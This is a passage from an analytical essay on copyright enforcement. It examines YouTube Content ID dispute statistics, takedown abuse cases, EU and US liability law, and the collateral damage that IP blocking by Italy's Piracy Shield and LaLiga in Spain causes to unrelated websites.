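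The first row reflects well on YouTube. When claimants choose to run ads, as they usually do, an uploader who responds promptly loses no income, though the money arrives late. But the film review has earned $685 by day five, so an uploader who misses the deadline loses most of the income even after winning the dispute.

When a claim blocks the video, there is no ad income to hold. YouTube usually warns uploaders of likely claims before publication, so they can dispute a claim first and publish after it is resolved. This works well for the cello lesson, but the film critic would publish the review a month after everyone else's.

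### How disputes ended

Uploaders won 67.42% of their disputes and 75% of their appeals in 2025, TorrentFreak reports. Another 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the claimant has to sue or give up. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, which means at most 106 lawsuits from 2.5 billion claims.

TorrentFreak put the uploaders' share for 2024 at "over 65%" in its story on that year's report, but at 70% in its story on 2025. The figures are probably compatible, because "over 65%" seems to be a rounded minimum. YouTube used the same phrase in its report on the second half of 2023, although its own chart showed 66.39%. So 70% is likely to be the better figure for 2024.

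The chart for late 2023 follows the disputes to their end.

| Outcome, second half of 2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader won the dispute | 2,775,188 | 64.9% |
| Claimant rejected the dispute and the uploader stopped | 1,320,482 | 30.9% |
| Uploader won on appeal | 97,175 | 2.3% |
| Uploader's appeal failed | 81,833 | 1.9% |

The shares are out of all 4.27 million challenges, including 94,343 from uploaders who appealed without first filing a dispute. Almost every uploader who lost had accepted the claimant's first refusal, and only 6% of those with a rejected dispute appealed.

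Some of the uploaders who stopped before appealing had probably realised that the claim was right. If they had all appealed and won at the same rate as those who did, another 717,000 claims would have been overturned. This estimate is too high because people with weak cases are more likely to give up.

The success rate for appeals rose from 54% in late 2023 to 75% in 2025, but claimants may not have become more willing to change their minds. More than half of the appeals in late 2023 came from uploaders who had skipped the dispute, so a change in that share could change the success rate. Claimants also let appeals expire, and YouTube counts those as wins for the uploader.

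Uploaders mainly risk a strike when they appeal. Claimants can also request a removal in response to a first dispute, but YouTube calls this very rare. Failed appeals led to 13,486 removals in late 2023, about one for every 13 appeals but only one for every 317 challenges overall. In the other 68,347 failed appeals, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Uploaders therefore backed down under the threat of a strike about five times as often as they had a video removed, although some may have done so because they were wrong.

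Only 2,996 of the 13,486 removals led to a counter-notification. If TorrentFreak's figure of 10,698 for 2025 measures the same thing, many of those uploaders may not have got their videos back either, because YouTube forwards only a minority of counter-notifications. Claimants very rarely sue, but that doesn't show that the other cases ended fairly.

### Claims that nobody defended

YouTube's success rate for disputes includes both claims that the claimant released and claims that expired. A claimant who releases a claim has responded to the uploader, but an expired claim may mean that nobody read the dispute.

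The only direct count covers 29 disputed claims that Berkowitz followed. Arnórsson and colleagues report that claimants released 8 of them and let the other 21 (72%) expire. The 29 claims weren't a random sample, since one researcher made all the uploads and chose the music. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of expired claims could be anywhere from about 54% to 85%. If 72% of the successful disputes in 2025 also ended with the claim expiring, about 6.3 million claims disappeared because the claimant didn't answer for 30 days.

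A correct claim can expire because nobody reviewed the dispute. Suppose a label pays a reviewer $20 an hour and each dispute takes a minute to check, which costs about 33 cents. If the video will earn the label only 20 cents, the label saves money by ignoring the dispute, even if it owns the song. A small publisher might also have nobody to read disputes in August.

A released claim wasn't necessarily invalid, because a label may withdraw a valid claim to keep a popular YouTuber happy. A claimant who reinstates a claim may be mistaken or dishonest. The outcome of a dispute therefore shows what the claimant was willing to do, which depends only partly on who was right.

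Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube's Transparency Report*, a legal commentary on the late 2023 figures, counts the roughly 2.7 million successful disputes as "abusive copyright actions", but most of the disputed claims were probably careless, or correct but undefended. The commentary also calls the 30-day process expeditious, and concludes that YouTube takes users' rights seriously but can't protect them completely.

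Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* is more sceptical, and doubts that a 30-day wait should count as a result in the uploader's favour. In the system's defence, it fairly points out that claimants gave way in 60% of disputes in early 2021, so they don't automatically reject every objection. Both views would be easier to assess if YouTube reported released and expired claims separately.

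### Who decides to dispute

The 67% can't be applied to undisputed claims, because uploaders who dispute claims tend to have stronger cases or more income at stake.

Whether uploaders dispute a claim also depends on their temperament and business model. *Fair Play*, an article from Berklee, the Boston music college, describes two musicians who respond differently. The guitar teacher Tomo Fujita never disputes claims, because the process takes too long and he uses his videos mainly to attract subscribers to his own website. Adam Neely, who makes videos about music theory, puts many hours into each one and disputes the claims. YouTube's success rate for disputes includes Neely's cases but leaves out the claims against Fujita, which count as unchallenged whether or not they were valid.

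EFF doubts that the high success rate of disputes shows a working appeals process, because some creators are afraid to dispute. If fear mostly deters people with doubtful cases, the remaining disputes will be unusually strong and the success rate will look high. Fear could instead lower the rate if it deters people with good cases and large channels.

### Samantha Shokin's folk song

Media Nov Records claimed musician Samantha Shokin's recording in October 2026 through a formal removal request, so she had no Content ID claim to dispute. Her case began at the stage where YouTube takes the video down and adds a strike.

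She had good evidence that the recording was hers. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reports that she recorded the 50-second song, "Bre Petrunko", during the pandemic and still had the original files. The YouTube video had about 125,000 views. DJs had sampled her voice in dozens of tracks after buying it in a pack from the company Loopmasters. Loopmasters had already accepted her claim to the recording, apologised for not having known, and begun paying her royalties.

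The uploader sent YouTube two counter-notifications, and YouTube refused both. In the second refusal, YouTube wrote that it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" and told her to contact the copyright holder. The song was in the public domain and the recording was her own, so this meant contacting Media Nov, which answered neither her nor Loopmasters.

Such a refusal removes most of the protection the law offers. The claimant's 10-business-day deadline to sue starts only after YouTube accepts the counter-notification and passes it on. Novaknown quotes Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, who said many platforms restore a video once the uploader asserts the rights to it, because doing so carries no risk for them.

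YouTube wants uploaders to explain clearly why they have the necessary rights, in addition to making the sworn statement that the statute requires. This is defensible because some objections have no legal basis. But YouTube says it can't decide who owns a work, and in this case it left the video down because the actual owner's explanation didn't satisfy it. In late 2023, it removed the video in 86.3% of web-form requests and forwarded 21.4% of counter-notifications. An objection was therefore much less likely to get through than a request, though this doesn't prove bias, because the two rates cover different people who make different mistakes.

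Media Nov replied only after Gault's news site, 404 Media, contacted it. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), the company first promised to investigate, blamed its silence on a spam folder and asked Shokin for audio files and other proof of ownership. It also mentioned Philip Koutev, a Bulgarian composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963, and said it held "certain rights" in the music. It didn't answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue had led to the claim.

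Minutes after asking for proof, Media Nov withdrew the request. It said the video had earned no revenue and received no views, although people had viewed it. It also said it was giving up no rights and intended to take legal action. YouTube restored the video about 24 hours later.

The Koutev argument might have had some substance if Shokin had performed that arrangement, but it couldn't make Media Nov the owner of her recording. Media Nov most likely withdrew because of the reporter's inquiry, since it had only just asked for her evidence and hadn't examined it.

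This case shows that an uploader can be right about the facts, use the official procedure twice and still depend on press coverage, which most uploaders in her position wouldn't get. One case can't show how often this happens, especially since reporters choose cases because they are outrageous.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

European Union law lets uploaders have a dispute reviewed by someone other than the claimant. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, requires large platforms to run an internal complaints system and forbids them from deciding complaints by software alone. Users can also take a case to a certified out-of-court body that is independent of both the platform and the claimant, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

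The complaint rules cover both removing content and restricting a user's ability to earn from it, so they arguably apply to Content ID claims that take ad income. YouTube could reply that the claimant, not YouTube, made the decision, or that the complaint rules in the EU's copyright directive apply instead.

eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, an article in a European law journal, gives the totals. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed around 30% of them, or about 50 million. Out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) dates the 1,800 cases to the first half of 2025.

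These totals cover everything from hate speech to nudity, so they don't give a reversal rate for copyright. The 52% also comes from people who cared enough to go to an outside body, just as the 67% for Content ID comes from people who cared enough to dispute a claim. The important difference is that somebody other than the claimant examined the cases behind the 52%, so a decision to overturn is at least a judgement about who was right.

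Copyright cases are hard to find in the published figures. The European Commission lists one Austrian dispute settlement body, RTR, which works in German and whose expertise includes intellectual property. RTR doesn't report how many final decisions it makes, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that nine bodies were working together in a network by 2026, so better figures may follow.

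Appeals Centre Europe, one of the main dispute bodies, handles cases about six social media platforms. Between November 2024 and August 2025, it received 343 eligible disputes about YouTube but could decide only 29 of them, or 8%. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes the centre's complaint that YouTube had sent it none of the disputed content. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. That concern may be legitimate, but the users still didn't get a decision. The centre said in its next report, which runs to March 2026, that the share of cases in which platforms send it the content had stopped rising.

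The disputes that Appeals Centre Europe accepted in that period concerned removed posts, pages and groups; suspended accounts; and harmful material that a platform had left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). A blocked video might qualify as removed content. The cellist's video, which stays online while a publisher collects its ad income, fits none of these categories.

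## Whether the law or the platform sets the objective

YouTube lets claimants decide most disputes over their own claims. One explanation is that American law makes it safe to remove a video and risky to leave it up. Another is that YouTube gave rights holders more than the law requires because it needed their music and films. Which explanation is right affects who could improve the system, since YouTube can change its own rules at any time but only Congress can change the law.

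### What a platform risks

A copyright owner who wins in an American court can ask for statutory damages without proving financial loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). In 2019 a jury ordered the internet provider Cox Communications to pay $1 billion over 10,017 works (Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*), or nearly $100,000 each. Higher courts threw out the award, so Cox never had to pay it. But Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, thinks the prospect of tens of thousands of such awards could be "devastating" even for rich companies, and wants Congress to revise the damages rule.

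A platform that removes a lawful video risks much less, because the safe harbour also covers removals and the platform's terms of service usually give it wide freedom to remove content. Restoring the video after a counter-notification is a condition of that legal protection. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026) points out that the law doesn't compel a service to honour a counter-notification. YouTube could therefore refuse both of Samantha Shokin's counter-notifications with little legal risk.

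Suppose a platform would earn another $5 from a video named in a takedown notice. Let p be the chance that the video infringes, c the chance that the owner of an infringed work sues and wins, and S the damages. Leaving the video up is profitable on average only if

p × c × S < $5.

The table gives the highest p at which the platform should leave the video up.

| Chance that the owner sues and wins (c) | Damages of $750 | Damages of $150,000 |
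|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Any | 3.3% |

These invented numbers leave out legal fees, which make removal even more attractive. The law's effect also depends on who is complaining. A film studio has lawyers and routinely registers its works with the Copyright Office, which an owner must do in good time to qualify for statutory damages. A home musician often has no lawyer and no registration. The same law can therefore make a platform cautious towards the studio but careless towards the musician, which fits the small owners' complaint.

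A host that ignores a valid notice loses its safe harbour for that material. A provider without a reasonable policy for ending repeat infringers' accounts can lose the safe harbour altogether, as Cox did. YouTube's strikes are therefore closer to what the law requires than Content ID claims are. But the law doesn't set a number of strikes, and YouTube chose three.

### The penalty for false notices

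Section 512(f) makes people liable for damages over knowingly false notices and counter-notifications, but courts rarely award them. JD Supra reports that no court did so until March 2015, more than 16 years after Congress passed the provision.

One obstacle is proving what the sender knew. In September 2023 the public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three notices about 15 videos posted by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists. The videos contained short excerpts from the station's recordings of city meetings. YouTube removed the videos and temporarily disabled the channel, days before a local election.

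Channel 781 sued, represented by EFF, and lost in 2026. The station's employee had read about fair use and watched a short video explaining it, but hadn't considered how little of the recordings the journalists used or that the recordings were factual. The judge accepted that this analysis "may have been deficient" but held that a sincere belief was enough, even if it was unreasonable, which is the standard from *Lenz*. EFF plans to appeal, and says there was strong evidence that the station objected to the journalists' politics. If so, the ruling allows a sender to have a bad motive as long as it believes its legal argument.

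Section 512(f) may not cover false claims of ownership. In *Ningbo Yituo v. GoPlus*, a dispute over a schematic drawing, the court held that the section penalises false statements about infringement, not about who owns the work, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025). On that reading, Shokin would have had no claim under section 512(f) for Media Nov's statement that it owned her recording. A federal court in Michigan took a different view in 2024 and found senders of takedown notices liable because they had no copyright interest in any of the material they reported.

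The perjury rule should cover this gap, since a sender swears that they have the owner's authority. But according to the same blog post, prosecutors have never brought a perjury case over a takedown notice.

Even a plausible case can fail after years of expense. In *Shaffer v. Kavarnos*, decided in August 2025, the plaintiff got as far as a trial before a judge, who called it a "close case" and ruled for the defendant (Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”* (2025)).

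Uploaders can also be sued under section 512(f) for what they write in a counter-notification. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a YouTuber named Cordova accused the owners of another channel of copying large parts of his videos and falsely asserting fair use to get their own videos restored. He also alleged that one of them had demanded $9,000. In January 2026 a judge let the case continue, which is rare, according to *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (2026) on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog. In *Executive Lens LLC v. Lee Rapkin* (Northern District of California), another judge let a company sue a lawyer who had filed a counter-notification for a client over 17 YouTube videos.

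Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so they don't show that courts treat uploaders more harshly than claimants. The rulings could still make lawyers reluctant to help uploaders. The money at stake may be trivial. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* reports that the company Viral DRM asked for at least $2,500 per case over false counter-notifications and received $1 for each.

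### What YouTube chose to build

Before Viacom sued it, YouTube had already begun promising rights holders more than section 512 requires. In September 2006 it agreed to give Warner Music a share of the advertising income from fans' videos containing Warner's music, and promised a system to identify those videos. Universal and Sony BMG made deals with YouTube the following month. The basic arrangement behind Content ID therefore came from private contracts, though YouTube also faced the threat of a lawsuit, since Universal's chief executive had said that September that YouTube owed his company tens of millions of dollars.

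Viacom sued YouTube in March 2007, and the case came to cover about 79,000 clips posted between 2005 and 2008. YouTube won in 2010, an appeals court partly revived the case in 2012, YouTube won again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014. The appeals court also rejected an argument that YouTube had lost its safe harbour by offering its identification tools only to selected partners. YouTube was free to choose whom to admit to Content ID, and it kept the system after winning.

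A January 2026 ruling makes the difference between the law and YouTube's system even clearer. Athos, a film company, argued that YouTube knew from its matching technology where other copies of Athos's films were, so it should have removed every match without waiting for notices (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc*). The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled for YouTube. The law doesn't require YouTube to police its site beyond responding to takedown notices, according to Bolado's (2026) summary of the decision in *11th Circ. Affirms YouTube Win Over DMCA Safe Harbor*.

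Section 512 therefore can't explain why Content ID scans uploads, why a few seconds of music can redirect a whole video's income, or why the claimant decides the appeal. It also can't explain the features that help uploaders, such as the absence of strikes. YouTube chose all of these, though it was bargaining with companies that could sue it.

Private arrangements can also exempt a claimant from section 512(f). In December 2011 Universal used YouTube's system to remove a promotional music video by the file-sharing company Megaupload, which then sued. Universal argued that section 512(f) didn't apply because it had acted under its contract with YouTube and hadn't sent a statutory notice. YouTube restored the video and said that its partners had no general right to remove videos they didn't own. The case ended without a ruling on Universal's argument.

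### What cheap false claims invite

Some people will deliberately make false claims if doing so costs little and can bring in money. From 2017 to 2021, two men in Arizona falsely claimed through their company, MediaMuv, to control more than 50,000 songs, many by Latin American musicians, and collected over $20 million in royalties through Content ID. They got access to Content ID through AdRev, whose president told senators in 2020 that his staff reviewed disputes carefully. Both men pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced one to 70 months in prison.

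The prosecutors relied on general laws against fraud, so dishonest claimants face some risk even if section 512(f) is weak. But the scheme lasted four years and took about $5 million a year, roughly 0.3% of what Content ID has recently paid out annually. A theft that size could ruin individual musicians and still be too small to notice in YouTube's totals.

MediaMuv exploited a payment system that YouTube had designed. Extortion through strikes depends more on the law, because a formal notice can remove a video immediately and the law requires some policy against repeat infringers. Christopher Brady, the man YouTube's policy director described to senators, sent false notices against people who made *Minecraft* videos. He told one who already had two strikes to pay $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. YouTube sued him under section 512(f) in August 2019. He settled that October, agreeing to pay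 $25,000 and to stop sending YouTube false notices (The Verge, *YouTube gets alleged copyright troll to agree to stop trolling YouTubers*, 2019). Most of the people Brady targeted probably couldn't have afforded such a lawsuit.

A claimant can use the same pressure when it actually owns the footage. In May 2025 the Indian YouTuber Mohak Mangal said ANI, a large news agency, had made copyright complaints about two of his videos and demanded 4.5 to 5 million rupees (roughly $55,000) for a licence. He said he had used about ten seconds of its footage in each. Other Indian creators reported similar demands. ANI replied that it owned the footage, that enforcing its copyright was lawful and not extortion, and that anyone who disagreed could go to court. It also sued Mangal for defamation, and he agreed to cut some of his wording.

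ANI has a point, because an owner may ask any price for a licence, and Indian law doesn't automatically permit short clips. But what other agencies charge would normally limit the price of ten seconds of news footage. A creator who would otherwise lose a channel with millions of subscribers may pay up to the value of the channel. The strike gives the owner that bargaining power even if the copying was lawful.

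Other claims seem to be about criticism rather than money. The bassist Danny Sapko got a strike in October 2026 after posting a video that accused another musician of faking his playing. Sapko said he was one step from losing his channel. *I am one step away from whole channel deletion* (Weller and Owen, 2026) reports that the strike was gone by the end of the month, after guitarists and bassists online had rallied around him. As in Shokin's case, publicity may have helped.

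Trendacosta (2026), in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, calls copyright claims, including Content ID claims, a shortcut for removing speech that someone dislikes. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly removed a news site's article about a search-marketing firm. Like Shokin's case, these examples can't show how common such abuse is.

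### When Europe made missed copies more expensive

Changes in the law offer a way to test whether the law or the platform sets the objective. If liability drives enforcement, platforms should have removed more uploads once Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive made them liable for copies they hadn't tried to filter.

Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock?*, looked for this effect on YouTube. In June 2022 they checked whether 83,676 German and French videos from a collection made in 2019 were still available. Of these, 6,311 were gone, but YouTube's messages cited a copyright complaint for only eight. The researchers therefore estimated how many removals were related to copyright. If YouTube gave no reason or had closed the account, they counted the missing video as copyright-related when it belonged to a category that attracts many claims, such as music, film, gaming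 or sport.

By this method, about 2.2% of the sample had disappeared for copyright reasons. Copyright accounted for 64% of removals in Germany and 40% in France, excluding videos that uploaders had made private. Germany's law took effect on 1 August 2021 and France's on 24 November. Dergacheva and Katzenbach consider Germany's earlier start the most plausible explanation for the difference, though they say they can't prove it.

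The timing makes that explanation doubtful. The countries' laws differed in this way for less than four months of a three-year period. Germany had 602 removals that the researchers didn't attribute to copyright. At France's ratio of copyright removals to other removals, Germany would have had about 395 copyright removals, but the researchers counted 1,079. The early start would have to explain about 684 extra removals in less than four months, which is more than Germany's non-copyright removals over all three years.

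YouTube might have prepared for the German law in advance, but it was also written to keep more short excerpts of copyrighted work online. A simpler explanation is that more German gaming and music videos disappeared for reasons unrelated to copyright. The method can't distinguish a copyright removal from a user deleting their own video.

Dergacheva and Katzenbach also found that channels had become more concentrated in a few genres, especially in Germany. But by 2022 YouTube had stopped using several categories, including Gaming and Sports, which could have changed the measure even if nothing was removed. Their *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024) adds that YouTube reported over 946,000 intellectual-property decisions to an EU database in 30 days of summer 2024, more than any other very large platform. That shows how heavily YouTube enforces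 copyright, but not whether Article 17 increased enforcement.

Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, studied platforms' published rules, not the videos they removed. They collected 514 documents from eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, in four rounds between July and November 2021. They checked them for six duties under the new German law.

| Duty | What the platforms' documents showed |
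|---|---|
| Filter uploads at rights holders' request | Most already had filters; four platforms extended their tools by November |
| Tell users about all the legal exceptions | Partial information on about half of the platforms |
| Let uploaders mark a use as lawful before it is blocked | Not clearly available on any platform |
| Provide a complaints procedure | Available on all eight before the law took effect |
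| Let trusted rights holders block an upload at once | Not described on any platform |
| Exclude people who misuse the procedures | Partial measures on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram |

YouTube gave more people access to the Copyright Match Tool but kept Content ID restricted. The lack of an option to mark a use as lawful matters most to critics.

Brieske and Peukert think the penalties may explain the pattern. A platform that filters too little can owe damages to rights holders. If it blocks too much, the German law only lets users' associations seek a court order, and only if the platform does so repeatedly. The platforms had built or extended the tools that protected them from damages and mostly neglected the new safeguard for uploaders.

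This supports the legal explanation if "the law" means its penalties rather than everything it says. But most of the filters came before the German law, so its penalties can't have caused them. The study is also limited because Brieske and Peukert read public documents without uploading test videos, and stopped less than four months after the law took effect. The EU's Court of Justice hadn't yet ruled on Article 17, so some platforms may have been waiting for its decision. Checking the same eight platforms again now would be more informative.

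### When the Supreme Court made them cheaper

The US Supreme Court, by contrast, narrowed providers' liability for their users' infringement on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers who repeatedly downloaded pirated music. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reports that Cox had received more than 163,000 notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers. The Court held that knowing about infringement wasn't enough to make Cox liable for contributing to it. To be liable, a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can show only if the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

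Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the new rule left internet providers with little reason to follow the DMCA. Mass Law Blog similarly argued that the Court removed the threat of liability that had made providers comply. Some lawyers expected less change. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicted that most providers would keep following the DMCA for extra protection, and a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* didn't expect "a material shift" in online enforcement.

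YouTube has more reason for caution than Cox because it stores the videos and could be sued for direct copyright infringement, as Lawful Masses points out. It could also face vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from an infringement it could have stopped. Cox escaped this liability because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, whereas YouTube can earn advertising income from the infringing video itself.

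Lower courts haven't settled how far a host can now ignore infringement notices. Six days after the *Cox* ruling, a California judge let the photographer Michael Grecco continue a lawsuit against Twitter, which he said had ignored notices about 111 works. The judge held that failing to act on the notices could itself be direct infringement. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026) doubts that this reasoning should survive an appeal, and notes that another California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June.

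There is little sign so far that *Cox* has made YouTube less willing to remove videos. YouTube removed Shokin's recording seven months after the ruling. One case can't establish a trend, and *Cox* is only a partial test, because YouTube still faces liability in Europe and some in the United States. Congress might also respond with stricter rules. At a House hearing in June 2026, lawmakers and witnesses repeatedly called for updating the DMCA, partly to deal with piracy (Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026)).

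YouTube's future transparency reports could provide better evidence. If courts confirm that hosts face less risk and YouTube keeps granting about the same share of similar web-form requests, fear of liability will explain less of its behaviour. If YouTube instead refuses more of the doubtful requests, the legal explanation will look stronger. Neither result would be much evidence about Content ID, which American law never required.

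## When blocking hits people outside the dispute

An uploader who gets a false Content ID claim has an account with YouTube, an email naming the claimant and a form for disputing the claim. Someone whose website becomes unreachable because a football league is fighting piracy may have none of these. These website owners, and the people trying to reach their sites, are the clearest examples of third parties to automated enforcement.

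### One address, thousands of sites

A website has a name, such as example.org, and runs on a computer with a numerical internet address. When someone types the name, their browser looks up the address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS) and then connects to it. An internet provider can block the domain by having its DNS server withhold the address, or block the address itself by dropping all traffic going there.

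Domain blocking is fairly precise, but viewers can avoid it by using another company's DNS server, and some piracy apps connect directly to an IP address without using a domain name. Blocking the address stops both, but many websites share addresses. Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and protects them from attacks, puts many customers behind one address and tells them apart by the name in each visitor's request. If an internet provider blocks that address, requests for all of those customers' sites fail before they reach Cloudflare. Cloudflare says in TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* that some addresses have hundreds of thousands or even millions of domains behind them.

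Other addresses are much safer to block. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined security blocklists and found that almost half of the listed addresses hosted only one domain. The number of bystanders affected therefore depends heavily on whether anyone checks who else uses an address before blocking it.

### How Piracy Shield works

Italy's parliament unanimously passed an anti-piracy law in July 2023, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, has run a blocking platform called Piracy Shield since February 2024. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, a study led from the University of Twente, describe the procedure:

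1. An authorised rights holder submits a "ticket" listing domains or addresses, with evidence that they carry an illegal stream.
2. The platform stores the evidence and passes the list to internet providers. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check it first.
3. The providers must block everything on the list within 30 minutes.
4. The blocks stay in place after the match.

The law makes the rights holder responsible for the ticket's accuracy. At first there was no procedure for unblocking an address. Since a revision in October 2024, the owner of a blocked site or address can ask AGCOM to lift the block, but must show that nothing illegal is happening there. Lifting the block can take up to five days. The revision also allowed the blocking of addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word.

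In February 2024, the platform's first month, blocking a Cloudflare address listed in a ticket made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. On the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Both services stopped working in Italy for several hours, and some effects lasted into the next day. Avoiding shared addresses wouldn't have prevented this outage, because the block was on a domain, but a quick look at the ticket by a person might have.

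### Counting the Italian bystanders

AGCOM doesn't publish its list of blocks, so Sommese and colleagues used a copy leaked online. The file came with a note describing its contents as random, but the researchers checked the entries against look-up pages run by AGCOM and an Italian internet provider, and they matched. By June 2025, rights holders had got 10,918 IP addresses blocked, and only 152 of those had been unblocked. More than half of the 42,654 blocked domains had been unblocked, but probably because the platform had reached its maximum number of entries and AGCOM had to make room.

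The researchers then searched for websites that no ticket had named but that depended on something blocked. They found 7,114 domain names, of which 1,931 still responded, and checked each of the 1,931 by hand.

| What the site was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 |
| Related to streaming | 617 |
| Impossible to tell, for example because the page was empty | 804 |

The 510 unrelated sites included 19 Albanian websites that shared a single IP address and the website of an Italian marketing company, which nobody in Italy could reach. Blocking had affected another 665 unrelated sites earlier.

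Brand Spur's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14m As Company Defies Piracy Shield Over DNS Blocking* (2026) reports that AGCOM answered Cloudflare's complaints about over-blocking by saying the addresses concerned were linked solely to illegal streaming and posed no risk to legitimate services. That may be true of most addresses on the list, but 131 of them, about 1% of the total, caused 508 of the 510 wrongful blocks. The count of wrongful blocks is a minimum, because it leaves out sites the researchers couldn't classify and services such as email.

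The harm to domains caught by the Italian blocks also lasted a long time, about 320 days on average. One reason is that hosting companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another, so a new customer can inherit a block that a pirate caused. Sommese and colleagues found 453 addresses that had been leased out after being blocked, only two of which had been released.

A Portuguese hosting company rented one such address. It noticed the problem when its email stopped reaching customers in Italy. It asked its supplier for a different address, but never learned that Piracy Shield was the cause. The disruption lasted 16 days and affected 325 domain names.

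The system has grown considerably since the study, and by October 2026 it had blocked more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable count of the unrelated sites among them.

### LaLiga's blocks in Spain

Spain's top football league, LaLiga, relies on a court order instead of a regulator. In December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona ordered internet providers to block addresses used for pirated matches. LaLiga had requested the order along with the broadcasting arm of Telefónica, which is itself one of the providers. According to Coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*, the ruling lists 123 addresses and lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their own discretion. By March 2025, LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, said about 3,000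 addresses were being blocked every weekend.

The best measurements come from *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that studies internet censorship. Volunteers' devices in Spain tested connections to websites between January and June 2026. OONI treated an IP address as blocked if, within an hour, over 90% of attempts to connect from a Spanish network failed while attempts from Frankfurt almost always succeeded. It then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

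The blocking affected 554,507 of those domains, or about 6%, at some point during the matches. In many individual hours, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses cut off more than 400,000 domains. A single address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592 domains. The affected sites included Amnesty International's Irish and Australian branches, the Australian Senate, Goodreads and the messaging service WeChat.

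Cloudflare paid for part of this work, and about 90% of the affected domains belonged to its customers. OONI says it did the research independently, and its data are public. A single hourly result can rest on as few as two failed connections. But the failures began shortly before kick-off and stopped soon after the final whistle, week after week and on several networks, and that pattern is hard to explain except by the blocks. A bigger weakness is that OONI only began looking up the domains' addresses in May, so for earlier months it had to assume that the addresses hadn't changed.

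The total also includes some of the pirate sites LaLiga was targeting, and it doesn't measure harm. Few people in Spain need the Australian Senate's website, but other sites matter a great deal to someone. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) describes Olivier Maras, a consultant in the province of Alicante who had lost access to his business for 115 hours.

OONI found that the Spanish provider Digi, rather than only dropping traffic, had intercepted connections to 7,334 addresses and answered with a false security certificate, the credential a browser uses to confirm that it has reached the real site. This interception is a privacy risk for visitors as well as an inconvenience.

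### Why the leagues want speed

Most people watch a match live, so a pirated stream does most of its damage within about two hours. A film studio can wait a day for a website to remove a copy, but a football league has little left to protect by then. LaLiga estimates that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600 million to €700 million a year, though Sommese and colleagues cite a LaLiga estimate of about €200 million. The Sports Rights Owners Coalition, which represents over 50 sports bodies, calls piracy an "existential threat to sport itself", according to News Media Coalition's *Spain's Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy*.

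AGCOM defended its 30-minute deadline in a reply published by the European Commission (2025). AGCOM cited a 2021 resolution in which the European Parliament said that illegal sports streams do the most harm in their first 30 minutes online. Parliament wanted them removed in real time, provided there was no doubt about who owned the rights or whether the broadcast was authorised. AGCOM also noted that Italian courts had rejected earlier challenges to its rules.

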